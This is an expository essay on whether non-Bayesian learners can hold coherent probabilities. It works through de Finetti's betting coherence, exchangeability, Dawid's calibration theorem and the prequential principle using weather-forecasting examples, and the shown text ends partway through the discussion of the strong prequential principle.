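# Can non-Bayesian learners have coherent uncertainty? Dawid's prequential principle and calibrated forecasting

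## Coherence, calibration and one-step forecasts

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible explanations of the data. As observations come in, the forecaster uses the rules of probability to combine the prior with the likelihood, the probability that each explanation gives to the data. The result is a revised distribution called the posterior. A non-Bayesian learner turns data into predictions without computing a posterior from a stated prior and likelihood. Many widely used algorithms work this way, including random forests and neural networks, which learn from past data by minimising some measure of error and then give a probability for the next case.

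The subject draws on two ideas about what could justify a probability. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tested probabilities by the bets that a person holding them would accept. In the 1980s, the British statistician A. Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, which judges a forecaster only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed.

Suppose a program trained on ten years of one town's weather data gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow happens only once, so the 70% is not a frequency. The program also has no stated prior, so nobody can defend the 70% as following correctly from an earlier belief. In what sense can a person who adopts that 70% hold a coherent belief?

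### Bets at one's own odds

De Finetti treated your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In the notation of *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), a fair bet on an event A at probability π returns c(A − π), where A equals 1 or 0 and the stake c may be positive or negative. A set of probabilities is coherent if no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose. A combination that is certain to lose is called a sure loss, or Dutch book.

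Suppose a person gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. They would then consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Both tickets together cost 1.20 and exactly one pays, so buying both loses them 0.20 whatever the weather. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, proved that prices on any finite set of events are coherent exactly when at least one probability distribution over the outcomes agrees with all of them, and that when none does, someone betting against the prices can guarantee a win. The usual laws of probability then follow from the requirement to avoid sure losses.

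The 70% alone cannot be incoherent, because any single number between 0 and 1 fits some distribution. Coherence is a relation among probabilities, so whether the program is coherent depends on which other probabilities come with the 70%.

The same test works with penalties instead of bets. A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score when he reports what he believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if he reports 70%, 0.25 if he reports 90%, and 0.30 if he reports 100%. The absolute gap is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 if he reports 70% but only 0.30 if he reports 100%. Nau shows that the betting test and the scoring test agree. Whatever the weather, the 60%/60% forecaster's penalties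 total 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, while 50%/50% would have given 0.50.

### Priors, order and frequencies

Let θ be the long-run share of wet days in a town. A uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. After one wet day, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by θ and rescales it, which gives a posterior density of 2θ. The probability that θ lies below one half falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the probability of rain on the next day, which is the posterior average of θ, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After r wet days out of n, the same calculation gives a probability of rain on the next day of (r+1)/(n+2), which is known as Laplace's rule.

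The calculation assumes that only the number of wet days matters, not their order. This is an assumption of exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a headache drug trial with 100 patients, designed so that there is no reason for the outcomes to depend on the patients' order. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If a forecaster's probabilities made the patients independent, fifty recoveries would not change the forecast for the fifty-first patient. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, add that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information, not the mechanism. When someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition,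 exchangeable probabilities are the same as if the composition had first been picked at random, although it is actually fixed and the forecaster just doesn't know it.

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other values. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, though he may well turn out not to be. *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* uses a simple example to show that calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always forecasts 50% are both calibrated in the long run, but the first has an average Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

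A model is misspecified when the process that produced the data is not among those it allows. Dawid's example is a forecaster who models days as independent, with one common chance of rain, in a place where today's weather depends on yesterday's. If it rains on 80% of days that follow a wet day and 20% of days that follow a dry day, half of all days are wet in the long run. Forecasts from Laplace's rule then settle near 50% and look calibrated, but they are much too low after a wet day. The forecaster's probabilities are still coherent because they are consistent with one another, even though they fit the weather badly.

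### From one-step forecasts to a joint distribution

A one-step forecast is the probability given to the next outcome after all earlier outcomes are known. A forecasting rule is a fixed procedure that gives a one-step forecast for every possible history. The weather program is such a rule if its makers retrain it each night on everything observed so far, using the same procedure and random seed.

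A rule of this kind settles far more than tomorrow. Multiplying its one-step forecasts along a history gives the probability of the whole history:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i).$$

Here f_i(x_i) is the probability that the rule gives to the i-th outcome in the history after seeing the first i − 1.

At each step the probabilities of wet and dry add to 1, so if we multiply the probabilities along each history of a given length, the products also add to 1. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, every forecasting rule therefore determines exactly one joint distribution over infinite sequences. Conversely, Dawid and Vovk (1999) note in *Prequential probability* that any joint distribution yields a forecasting rule by conditioning, at least on histories to which it gives positive probability. In *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, Berti, Dreassi and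 colleagues (2022) count not having to choose a prior as a main advantage of starting from a forecasting rule.

Together with Nau's theorem, this implies that any fixed rule is coherent in a weak sense. Some distribution agrees with all of the rule's one-step forecasts, so a person who answers every other question from that distribution avoids a sure loss.

Laplace's rule illustrates the multiplication, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. For the history 1,1,0, the rule gives the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and the product is 1/12. For 0,1,1, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the product is again 1/12. The remaining order, 1,0,1, also gets 1/12.

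A rule that looks almost the same as Laplace's shows how weak this sense of coherence is. It forecasts 50% on the first day and the observed frequency r/n from then on. After one wet day it gives rain 100%, and after one dry day 0%, so its joint distribution puts half the probability on endless rain and half on endless drought. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this example as a warning. With 100 observations the two rules differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap keeps shrinking, but Laplace's rule gives the sequence 1,1,0 a probability of 1/12 and the frequency rule gives it zero. The frequency rule is still coherent. It fails only a stricter test, which Nau distinguishes, that also forbids bets a person can lose but cannot win. For example, someone who quotes 100% for rain would give away,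 for nothing, a ticket that pays out if the day is dry.

### Three grades of coherence

Since every fixed rule clears that bar, the useful distinctions lie higher up. There are three grades, each demanding more than the one before.

A forecasting rule that starts at a 50% chance of rain, then gives 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry day, has a joint distribution, as any other such rule does. That distribution is the right one for the town where rain follows rain.

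A learner has the martingale property if its forecast does not change on average when it learns from data it generated itself. Laplace's rule has this property. After one wet day its forecast is 2/3. If the next day is simulated from that forecast, it is wet with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and dry with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is still 2/3. The 80/20 rule, which forecasts 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, lacks the property. After a wet day, the average of its next forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is a defect if the user has judged that the order of the days carries no information, because the learner is then changing its view based on data it made up. It is not a defect if each day's weather really depends on the previous day's. Fortini and Petrone explain that when a rule with the martingale property generates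 a sequence, its forecasts and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit.

**The sequence is exchangeable.** Here de Finetti's representation theorem applies. For an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s there is exactly one distribution Π on the interval from 0 to 1 such that every history with s ones among n outcomes has probability

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\Pi(\theta).$$

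Π acts as a prior on θ, and the rule's forecasts match those from Bayesian updating of Π. For Laplace's rule Π is uniform, and the integral of θ²(1 − θ) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the same value the multiplication gave. The frequency rule is also exchangeable. Its Π puts half the probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so its implied prior rules out any town with mixed weather. This explains the rule's behaviour better than small samples do. A non-Bayesian learner at this grade is Bayesian in effect, however it is implemented, but its implied prior can be a bad one.

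Exchangeability requires a forecasting rule to ignore the order of past data, but Dreassi and colleagues stress that this is not sufficient. Fortini and Petrone give the missing condition, which is that the next two outcomes must also be interchangeable. For example, a rule might give a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then 90% on the second day if the first was wet and 30% if it was dry. A single past day has no order, so the rule meets the first condition so far, but it gives wet-then-dry a probability of 5% and dry-then-wet 15%. No prior on θ produces those numbers, so it is meaningless to speak of "the prior induced by" such a rule.

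Every exchangeable rule has the martingale property, but a rule with that property may not be exchangeable, because it can keep its forecasts steady on average and still respond to the order of the observations. Berti and colleagues cite a result showing that such a rule is not stationary, meaning that shifting the whole sequence in time changes its distribution.

The theorem also implies that a single forecast does not reveal epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) considers exchangeable components that each fail with probability 10%. If the posterior puts all its probability on a failure rate θ of 0.1, four components all fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If it splits evenly between 0.01 and 0.19, the forecast for any one component is still 10%, but the chance of four failures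 is more than six times as large. The complete forecasting rule reveals this split because it also specifies what the forecast would become after one failure, after two, and so on.

### Where incoherence can still enter

The guarantee covers one rule and the answers derived from it. In practice, people often put separate questions to separate models, or the same question to one model in different words, and then the answers need not fit a single distribution. Nau gives an example with a conditional probability, which he defines by a bet that is called off, with the price refunded to the buyer, if the condition fails. In weather terms, suppose one model gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of rain the day after if tomorrow is wet. Those numbers imply a 20% chance of rain on both days, but a second model gives 40%.

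A person who trusts all three numbers will buy the "both days" ticket for 0.40, sell the called-off ticket for 0.40, and sell four tenths of a ticket on tomorrow's rain for 0.20, which leaves 0.20 in hand. If tomorrow is dry, the person refunds the 0.40 for the called-off ticket. If only tomorrow is wet, the person owes 0.40 for the ticket on tomorrow's rain. If both days are wet, the two full tickets cancel out and the person again owes 0.40. The person loses 0.20 in every case.

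The other route, changing the rule along the way, is more contested. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster quotes 50% for rain on Tuesday and 60% for rain on Wednesday if Tuesday is wet, but after a wet Tuesday she will quote 50% for Wednesday. On Monday she buys the called-off ticket on Wednesday for 0.60 and a tenth of a ticket on Tuesday for 0.05. If Tuesday is dry, she gets her 0.60 back and loses the 0.05. If Tuesday is wet, she gains 0.05 on the small ticket but loses 0.10 by selling the Wednesday ticket at her new price of 0.50, so she again loses 0.05 overall. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three wagers that costs the agent two cents whatever happens.

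The trick works only if the bettor knows in advance that the change is coming and the forecaster committed herself on Monday. Berti and colleagues point out that someone who chooses each one-step forecast only when its turn comes can make any forecast without contradicting the earlier ones.

Dawid's recalibration example depends on the same point. A forecaster notices that it rained on only 20% of the days he gave a 30% chance, and decides to say 20% whenever he would have said 30%. Dawid concludes that this makes him incoherent, even though it looks sensible. His 30% already took account of everything he knew, including his poor record, so he now holds two probabilities for the same event on the same information. A program with a correction step built in from the start is not incoherent in this way, because its corrected outputs are the forecasts of a different fixed rule with its own joint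 distribution.

Some changes lower a learner's coherence by a grade without exposing it to a sure loss. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that being Bayesian at every sample size, with a prior that depends on the sample size, does not guarantee one overall distribution under which the forecasts form a martingale. For example, the forecast (r + √n/2)/(n + √n), after r wet days in n, is the exact Bayesian answer under a prior worth √n imaginary days, half of them wet. After one wet day it gives 75%, but if the next day is simulated from that forecast, the updated forecasts average 72%. Because the rule is fixed, a joint distribution exists, but no single prior produces these forecasts. Tuning a learner's regularisation to the size of the data set can have the same effect.

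These tests apply only to the learner's forecasts. Albanese (2026) concludes in *Constructive Probability* that coherence is a standard for outputs, and that computing a posterior is only one way to meet it. The standard applies to any method that issues probabilities, including one that minimises error without forming a posterior, and methods that do compute a posterior face no extra requirement. Berti and colleagues go further and call anyone who directly picks a forecasting rule a Bayesian, whatever distribution results. That is a generous use of the word, since it covers both the frequency rule and the 80/20 rule. Albanese's version is easier to accept, provided one says which grade of coherence is required. The weather program's 70% meets the lowest grade once its rule is fixed. Whether it meets the highest grade depends on how it treats the order of the days, and meeting that grade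 would be undesirable in a town where rain tends to follow rain.

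## The weather forecaster: Dawid's calibration theorem

A forecaster who treats all days alike, in a town where rain tends to follow rain, is coherent but badly wrong. Yet Dawid showed in 1982 that a coherent forecaster, whatever distribution he holds, must be certain that his forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. Dawid thought this was bad news for coherence, and his abstract refers to its "destructive implications".

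### Forecasts with feedback

Each evening, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out. His forecasts all come from one subjective distribution, Π, over everything he could ever observe. Each forecast is the probability that Π gives to rain tomorrow, conditional on what he knows tonight. Π must obey the laws of probability, but it need not be sensible.

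To check the forecaster, we use a selection rule to pick out some days, then compare the share of those days that were wet with the average probability of rain he gave for them. Dawid's only restriction on the rule is that whether it includes tomorrow must depend only on what the forecaster knows tonight. "Every day", "every day after a wet day" and "every day on which he says something between 29% and 31%" all qualify. "Every day that turns out dry" does not, because the frequency of rain on those days is zero whatever he forecast.

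Let Y_i be 1 if day i is wet and 0 if it is dry, let f_i be the forecast for that day, and let ξ_i be 1 if the rule selects the day and 0 otherwise. After k days the rule has selected ν_k of them, and the two numbers to compare are

$$p_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i Y_i,\qquad \bar f_k=\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i f_i .$$

Dawid proved that, with Π-probability one, p_k − f̄_k tends to zero if the number of selected days grows without limit. Π is the forecaster's own probability distribution, so the theorem does not guarantee that the forecasts will be calibrated to the actual weather.

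If the rule selects the days on which he says roughly 30%, the theorem implies he is certain that about 30% of them will be wet, which is calibration in the ordinary sense. The theorem also covers events that he chooses as he goes along. If each evening he names an interval that he thinks has a 75% chance of containing the next day's maximum temperature, he must be certain that three quarters of the intervals will be correct in the long run.

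The test is powerful because we can choose which days to check. In the town where rain tends to follow rain, Laplace's rule looks calibrated over all days. To catch a model like this, Dawid suggests selecting only the days that follow a wet day. The forecasts for those days still average about 50%, although 80% of them are wet.

### The proof

The argument takes four steps, and coherence enters only at the beginning.

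Take the error on a single day, Y_i − f_i. Given what the forecaster knows the evening before, its expected value under Π is zero, simply because f_i is his conditional probability of rain. He also knows that evening whether the rule selects the day, and how many days it will have selected by then. We can therefore multiply the error by ξ_i/ν_i, which gives the n-th selected day a weight of 1/n, and the expected value is still zero. The running total

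$$U_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\xi_i}{\nu_i}\,(Y_i-f_i)$$

If each day is selected before its outcome is known, the running sum of the differences between outcomes and forecasts on the selected days is a martingale under the forecaster's own probabilities, meaning its expected next change is always zero. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a game he considers fair.

Next comes a bound on how far the total can spread. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, and under Π the errors on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of U_k is therefore at most

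$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{2^2}+\tfrac1{3^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx 0.41,$$

where π is the circle constant, and this holds however many days go by.

By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale whose variance stays bounded converges to a finite value with probability one. So the forecaster is certain that U_k converges.

The last step uses Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sequences of numbers. If the sum of a_n/n converges, the average of the a_n goes to zero. Here a_n is the error on the n-th selected day, and the average is p_k − f̄_k. The lemma is plausible because if the errors kept averaging 0.1, the sum of a_n/n would grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit, so it could not converge.

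Dawid uses the same argument to show also that the gap shrinks faster than ν_k^(−α) for any α below one half, which is nearly as fast as ordinary sampling error shrinks.

Dawid also shows that if the weather comes from one of the processes that the forecaster's model allows, and his prior rules none of them out, then under mild conditions his forecasts approach the true probabilities and really will be calibrated. A clear failure of calibration therefore discredits the whole model. If the model is misspecified, the forecaster is still certain that he will be calibrated, but this result no longer guarantees it.

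### Eighty days out of a hundred

The theorem extends a more intuitive result that John Pratt set out in an unpublished Harvard seminar paper in 1962. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a median for tomorrow's maximum temperature, a value he thinks the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Whatever has happened so far, he gives a probability of 1/2 to tomorrow's maximum being above the median. He therefore gives any particular pattern of "above" and "below" over 100 days a probability of (1/2)^100, as he would for 100 fair coin tosses, even though the temperatures depend heavily on one another and his medians change with the seasons.

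Now suppose the temperature exceeds his median on 80 of the 100 days. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 1.8 billion, so anyone else would conclude that his medians run low. But he must still think the temperature on day 101 is as likely to fall below his median as above it, because the probability of a 101-day pattern divided by the probability of its first 100 days is again 1/2. He can raise the median, and a long warm spell may well lead him to. But whatever median he chooses, he cannot think it is probably too low, because then it would not be his median.

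Dawid writes that a coherent forecaster in this position "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence. This put him at odds with Harrison (1977), who had argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* that a person unsure whether his probabilities will match the frequencies never sees two events as independent. Harrison's conclusion is reasonable for questions answered all at once, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, because the same fallible person answers them all. With daily feedback, however, Pratt's argument shows that a coherent forecaster must treat the above/below events as independent, so Harrison's doubter cannot be coherent.

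### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is never to give probability zero to anything that could happen. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because a dart must land somewhere, yet the probability of its hitting any exact point is zero. Dawid therefore limits the rule to events that a person cannot reasonably ignore, and he finds it compelling in that form.

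Poor calibration is surely such an event. Dawid reports that Murphy and Winkler (1977) found experienced weather forecasters well calibrated on the whole, but other studies found people who were poorly calibrated, and no realistic forecaster is certain of his own record. Yet coherence requires him to give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero. Like quoting 100% for rain, this satisfies de Finetti's definition of coherence but not the stricter one, which forbids bets that can lose but cannot win. It also violates Cromwell's rule, and Dawid writes that his confidence in the "universal applicability of the theory of coherence" is shaken.

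The obvious repair, recalibrating, would make him incoherent, since his forecasts already take account of his record.

Dawid contrasts this forecaster with a computer program for medical diagnosis, tuned on one set of patients and then applied to new ones. The program may imply a distribution that gives zero probability to its own miscalibration, but the doctors don't have to believe it. They use the program while it seems to work, and change it or throw it out when its predictions clash with what happens to patients. The coherent forecaster differs from the doctors because Π must already include all his doubts. Dawid advises him to treat Π as the doctors treat the program anyway, and to modify or replace it when its forecasting record is poor, even though this is incoherent.

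This position suits a non-Bayesian learner. A weather program's fixed forecasting rule implies a joint distribution, so the theorem applies to that distribution, but the program's user need not share the resulting certainty that its forecasts will be calibrated. Under Dawid's later prequential principle, the forecasts are assessed without reference to Π.

He admits there is "no guarantee" that the incoherent process would perform any better than a coherent one, even in calibration. For example, suppose a forecaster says 30% on 100 days, and 30% is exactly right. There is still about a 1.6% chance that 20 or fewer of those days are wet. If the forecaster checks ten forecast values under six selection rules each, with 100 days in every check, then on average about one of the 60 results will look this bad by luck alone. If he responds by saying 20%, he makes a good forecast worse and raises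 his expected Brier score by 0.01 per day. Dawid partly guards against this by asking the forecaster to choose the check in advance. He compares the procedure to a classical hypothesis test, and concedes that he can see no clear logical principles for the details. This objection does not affect the median example, because a one-in-1.8-billion result would stand out among any number of checks a person could carry out.

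### Can a forecaster put his doubts into Π?

The statistician Joseph Kadane, whose comment the journal printed with the paper, accepted the theorem and did not find its conclusion unreasonable. On his reading, the forecaster believes that in the infinitely far future he will have learned everything he can about the next day's rain, leaving only some irreducible chance. Kadane then asked which finite record should convince anyone of miscalibration, since no finite run of days constrains a limit. For example, the temperature could exceed the median on 80 of the first 100 days and still exceed it on half of all days in the long run.

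This is correct as a point about limits, but the median example does not depend on a limit. The forecaster assigned a probability of one in 1.8 billion to a result of 80 out of 100, and it happened. A better defence is that improbable things happen all the time, and a coherent person abandons one explanation only in favour of another.

He can do so if he had the other explanation in mind beforehand. Suppose he gets his nightly figures from a fixed method, and gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that temperatures exceed those figures 80% of the time instead of 50%. If they exceed the figures on 80 of 100 days, that record is about 235 million times as probable under this hypothesis as under the 50% rate. He then holds the hypothesis at odds of about 235 to 1 and coherently issues medians well above the method's figures. But his doubt concerns the method. He is as certain as ever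 about the forecasts he issues, which already take that doubt into account.

So the dispute is about whether one distribution can represent every doubt a person ought to have. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior is calibrated on every possible sequence. Kadane also objects that to write down Π in full, a forecaster would have to list everything he might learn on each future day, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of yet, say how each would change his forecast, and never forget anything. Kadane calls this beyond human capability, and uses it to question how far the theorem describes real people.

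The objection seems to help Dawid more than it hurts him. Kadane asks why a forecaster should change anything after a bad run, given that Π already contains his response to it. That is a good question for someone who has completed the elicitation, but Dawid's advice is for everyone else, who works with a partial Π and will sooner or later meet a record that it doesn't cover. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot makes a similar complaint about Bayesian approaches in general, which he argues rule out humility about one's chances of success in certain situations.

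### Forecasts without feedback

Whether a forecaster expects to be calibrated depends largely on the daily feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviewed the theorems and found that an assessor who learns each outcome before the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. An assessor who gets no feedback on a set of events he judges exchangeable expects to be calibrated only if he also judges them independent.

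A coherent forecaster who gets no feedback can be certain that he is miscalibrated. For example, a person might write down a median estimate for each of 100 unfamiliar quantities and learn none of the answers until the end. He thinks it equally likely that his estimates run low, so that 80% of the true values lie above them, or that they run high, so that only 20% do. For each quantity, his probability that the true value lies above his estimate is then 1/2, as it should be for a median. But he is sure that the overall share will be near 80% or near 20%, rather than near the 50% that calibration requires.

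Suppose he now learns the answers one at a time. If the first true value lies above his estimate, his probability that the second will too rises from 50% to 68%. After ten answers, eight of them above, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that his estimates run low, and his probability that the next value will lie above his estimate is nearly 80%. From then on, his probabilities will match the frequencies. Feedback removes the miscalibration he expected, so he no longer expects any.

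Laboratory studies of calibration often use general-knowledge questions like these. Kadane and Lichtenstein point out that earlier studies had not tested whether people see the events as independent, though they suspect the studies were right to find widespread overconfidence. They are more doubtful about the practical use of such studies, and suggest that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced effort.

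### Correcting by the number alone

*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) proves another result about recalibration, one that doesn't involve a sequence of days. It considers corrections that depend only on the stated probability, such as changing every 80% to 70%, whatever the event. If the probabilities obey the laws of probability both before and after such a correction, the correction changes nothing.

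We can divide tomorrow's possible maximum temperatures into five ranges that the forecaster thinks equally likely, at 20% each. If the correction turned 20% into 15%, the five corrected probabilities would add up to 75%, but they must add up to 100% because one of the ranges must occur. So the correction must leave 20% unchanged. The event "one of the first two ranges" has probability 40%, and its corrected probability must be the sum of two corrected 20%s, which is again 40%. The same reasoning works for any number of equally likely ranges, and any quantity with a continuous distribution can be divided into as many as we like. The correction must therefore leave every fraction unchanged.

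This does not rule out all corrections. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can change 80% for rain to 70% and 20% for no rain to 30%, because that correction depends on the event as well as the number. Dawid's forecaster, who wants to change 30% for rain to 20%, passes the test in the same way. His only difficulty is that 30% is already his probability for rain.

Kadane and Fischhoff also allow that the numbers people give may not be coherent probabilities, in which case a correction might help, but they still advise caution. When people choose the likelier of two answers and state their confidence, they tend to be overconfident on hard questions, where perhaps 60% of answers are right, and underconfident on easy ones, where perhaps 80% are. A plausible explanation is that they expect a test of medium difficulty and anchor on that. A correction learned from a hard test would then lower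 confidence on an easy test, when it should raise it. They prefer to give people prompt, unambiguous feedback and an incentive to be candid, so that the answers need no correction.

### Is calibration worth wanting?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave a different response to Dawid in 1985, arguing roughly that calibration was never a good standard and that a coherent forecaster can ignore it without harm. He pointed out that over the long run, with feedback, calibration cannot favour one coherent opinion over another, since every coherent forecaster is sure of being well calibrated. Over the short run, he argued, judging forecasters by calibration rewards them for stating probabilities they don't believe.

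Suppose a forecaster has said 20% on nine days, one of which was wet, and tonight he is 90% sure of rain. If he says 90%, his 20% days stay at one wet day in nine, and the frequency of rain on his only 90% day will be either 100% or 0%. If he says 20%, there is a 90% chance that two of his ten 20% days will have been wet, exactly matching his forecast. A calibration score therefore gives him an incentive to say 20% when he believes 90%. The Brier score removes this incentive, because its expected penalty is 0.09 if he says 90% and 0.58 if he says 20%.

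The argument is decisive against using short-run calibration as a score. It has less force against Dawid, who never proposes rewarding anyone for short-run calibration and who tests calibration under every admissible selection rule. He grants that a forecaster could improve his apparent record a little by such tricks, but the misreports would show up as poor calibration once someone selected days of the kind on which he misreported, such as those with a falling barometer. The claim that calibration cannot favour one coherent opinion over another is true only of what forecasters expect. Two coherent forecasters may be equally sure that they will be calibrated, yet the actual weather can show that only one of them was.

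Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, goes further and denies that limiting frequencies are relevant to the probability of any event. He redefines good calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion and proves that, under this definition, every coherent opinion is well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but it also makes calibration useless as a check, because a coherent forecaster whose medians run low still counts as well calibrated. Lad allows a subjectivist to attribute a bad run to luck, as long as he balances this against a sense that his own knowledge was inadequate. The forecaster in the median example cannot do this within Π, because he gave no probability to inadequacy and so must attribute the whole run to luck.

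Some practicing Bayesians want both coherence and calibration. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, writes that he wants his analyses to be internally consistent, but that this isn't enough to make them good answers to real questions, because a coherent Bayesian can always choose an extremely strong prior.

### From frequencies back to the rules of probability

All these arguments start from coherence and derive consequences for calibration. In *Calibration*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) went in the opposite direction. He wanted to justify the rules of probability for personal opinions without mentioning bets. John Maynard Keynes had challenged those who explain probability by frequency to say why a person's probabilities for single events should obey the probability calculus, and van Fraassen took up that challenge.

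Van Fraassen's strategy copies the form of the betting argument, in which a decision is unreasonable if it could not possibly turn out well. For de Finetti's bettor, turning out well means not losing money, and for van Fraassen's forecaster it means that his probabilities match the frequencies. One rainy or dry day can neither match nor fail to match 70%, so the forecaster may add as many imaginary days as he likes, provided he would give them the same probabilities for every kind of weather. His opinions pass the test if the weather on those days could bring the frequencies arbitrarily close to his probabilities.

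The added days must be alike in this way. Otherwise, a person could give 1/6 to rain and 1/6 to no rain, then add a thousand rolls of a fair die with 1/6 for each ace, and the good record on the die would hide the incoherent weather forecast. Van Fraassen also checks each kind of event separately. Suppose that over 100 days it never rains, "rain or snow" is true on 50 days and "rain, snow or hail" on 60, and a forecaster gives the three events 30%, 50% and 30% every day. If we pool the two events at 30%, 60 of the 200 statements are true, so he is perfectly calibrated. Yet he gives "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", even though the second implies the first.

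Under these conditions, van Fraassen proves that opinions pass exactly when they obey the rules of probability for finite combinations of events. The person from the last section gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain. On any collection of days the two frequencies add up to 100%, but his probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one of them must be off by ten points or more, however many days he adds. Conversely, if his probabilities obey the rules, he can choose the weather on the extra days so that each kind occurs in very nearly the right proportion.

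On this account, the weather program's 70% is a claim about how often it would rain on days that the program treats the same way as tomorrow. This meaning involves neither a bet nor a prior. The account also justifies the probability rules only if one accepts that the purpose of opinions is to match frequencies, which Seidenfeld and Lad reject. Even then, the standard is no stronger than de Finetti's. Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. That person is coherent, and he also passes van Fraassen's test because his forecasts would all be right in some possible run of weather.

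## Judging forecasts by their record alone: the prequential principle

Judging whether the person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day holds a good opinion requires comparing the forecasts with the weather that follows. In 1984, Dawid proposed a systematic way to do this, which he called prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". A judge compares a run of one-step forecasts with the outcomes at the end of the run.

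Suppose the odd-day believer is right and the town's weather strictly alternates, wet on day 1, dry on day 2, wet on day 3 and so on. A second forecaster has noticed only that half of all days are wet, and every evening gives a 50% chance of rain. Both forecasters are coherent, so we have to choose between them by their records.

### What the judge may use

The weak prequential principle, as Dawid and Vovk state it, is that any criterion for the agreement between forecasts and outcomes should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. It doesn't matter how the forecaster arrived at the numbers, or what he would have forecast if the outcomes had been different. Dawid's lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* describe the approach as "black-box" because its user cares about the performance of the forecasts and not the theory behind them. The same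 criterion applies to a Bayesian with a carefully chosen prior, a neural network and a person who names a number each evening.

The principle excludes some tests that look reasonable. In Dawid and Vovk's example, a judge might require the share of wet days to match the average marginal probability of rain. The marginal probabilities are those that the forecaster's joint distribution gave to rain on each day before the first day began.

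Suppose the alternating town has two forecasters. One treats every day as the toss of a fair coin. The other says 50% while the weather strictly alternates, but if two days in a row are alike, he will say 90% from then on. The pattern never breaks, so both say 50% every day and their records are identical. But the second forecaster initially expected the pattern to break soon, so his marginal probability of rain, calculated at the outset, is 70% for day 3, 80% for day 4 and nearly 90% by day 10. Half the days are wet, so the criterion passes the first forecaster and fails the second because of forecasts he never gave.

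Forecasters who have done nothing wrong can also fail the criterion. Laplace's rule gives every day a 50% marginal probability of rain. In a town where 80% of days are wet, its one-step forecasts rise to about 80% and match the frequency of rain, but its marginal probabilities stay 30 points too low.

Dawid's slides contain a good argument for ignoring the theory behind the forecasts. In everyday terms, suppose a laboratory takes many readings of one fixed temperature with a thermometer that has an unknown constant offset. The average reading settles at the true temperature plus the offset. The shared offset makes all the readings correlated, but the best-fitting model estimates the correlation as zero and underestimates the overall variance. Every parameter estimate is wrong, yet a forecast of the next reading based on the observed average and spread gets closer to the correct forecast as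 the readings accumulate.

### The strong principle

To say that a forecaster did worse than chance would explain, a judge needs a probability distribution for the outcomes. The natural choice is the forecaster's own joint distribution, but the judge has seen only the part of it that produced the issued forecasts. The strong prequential principle therefore requires that a criterion's sampling behaviour, such as its significance level, not depend on the rest of that distribution, at least when the record is long.

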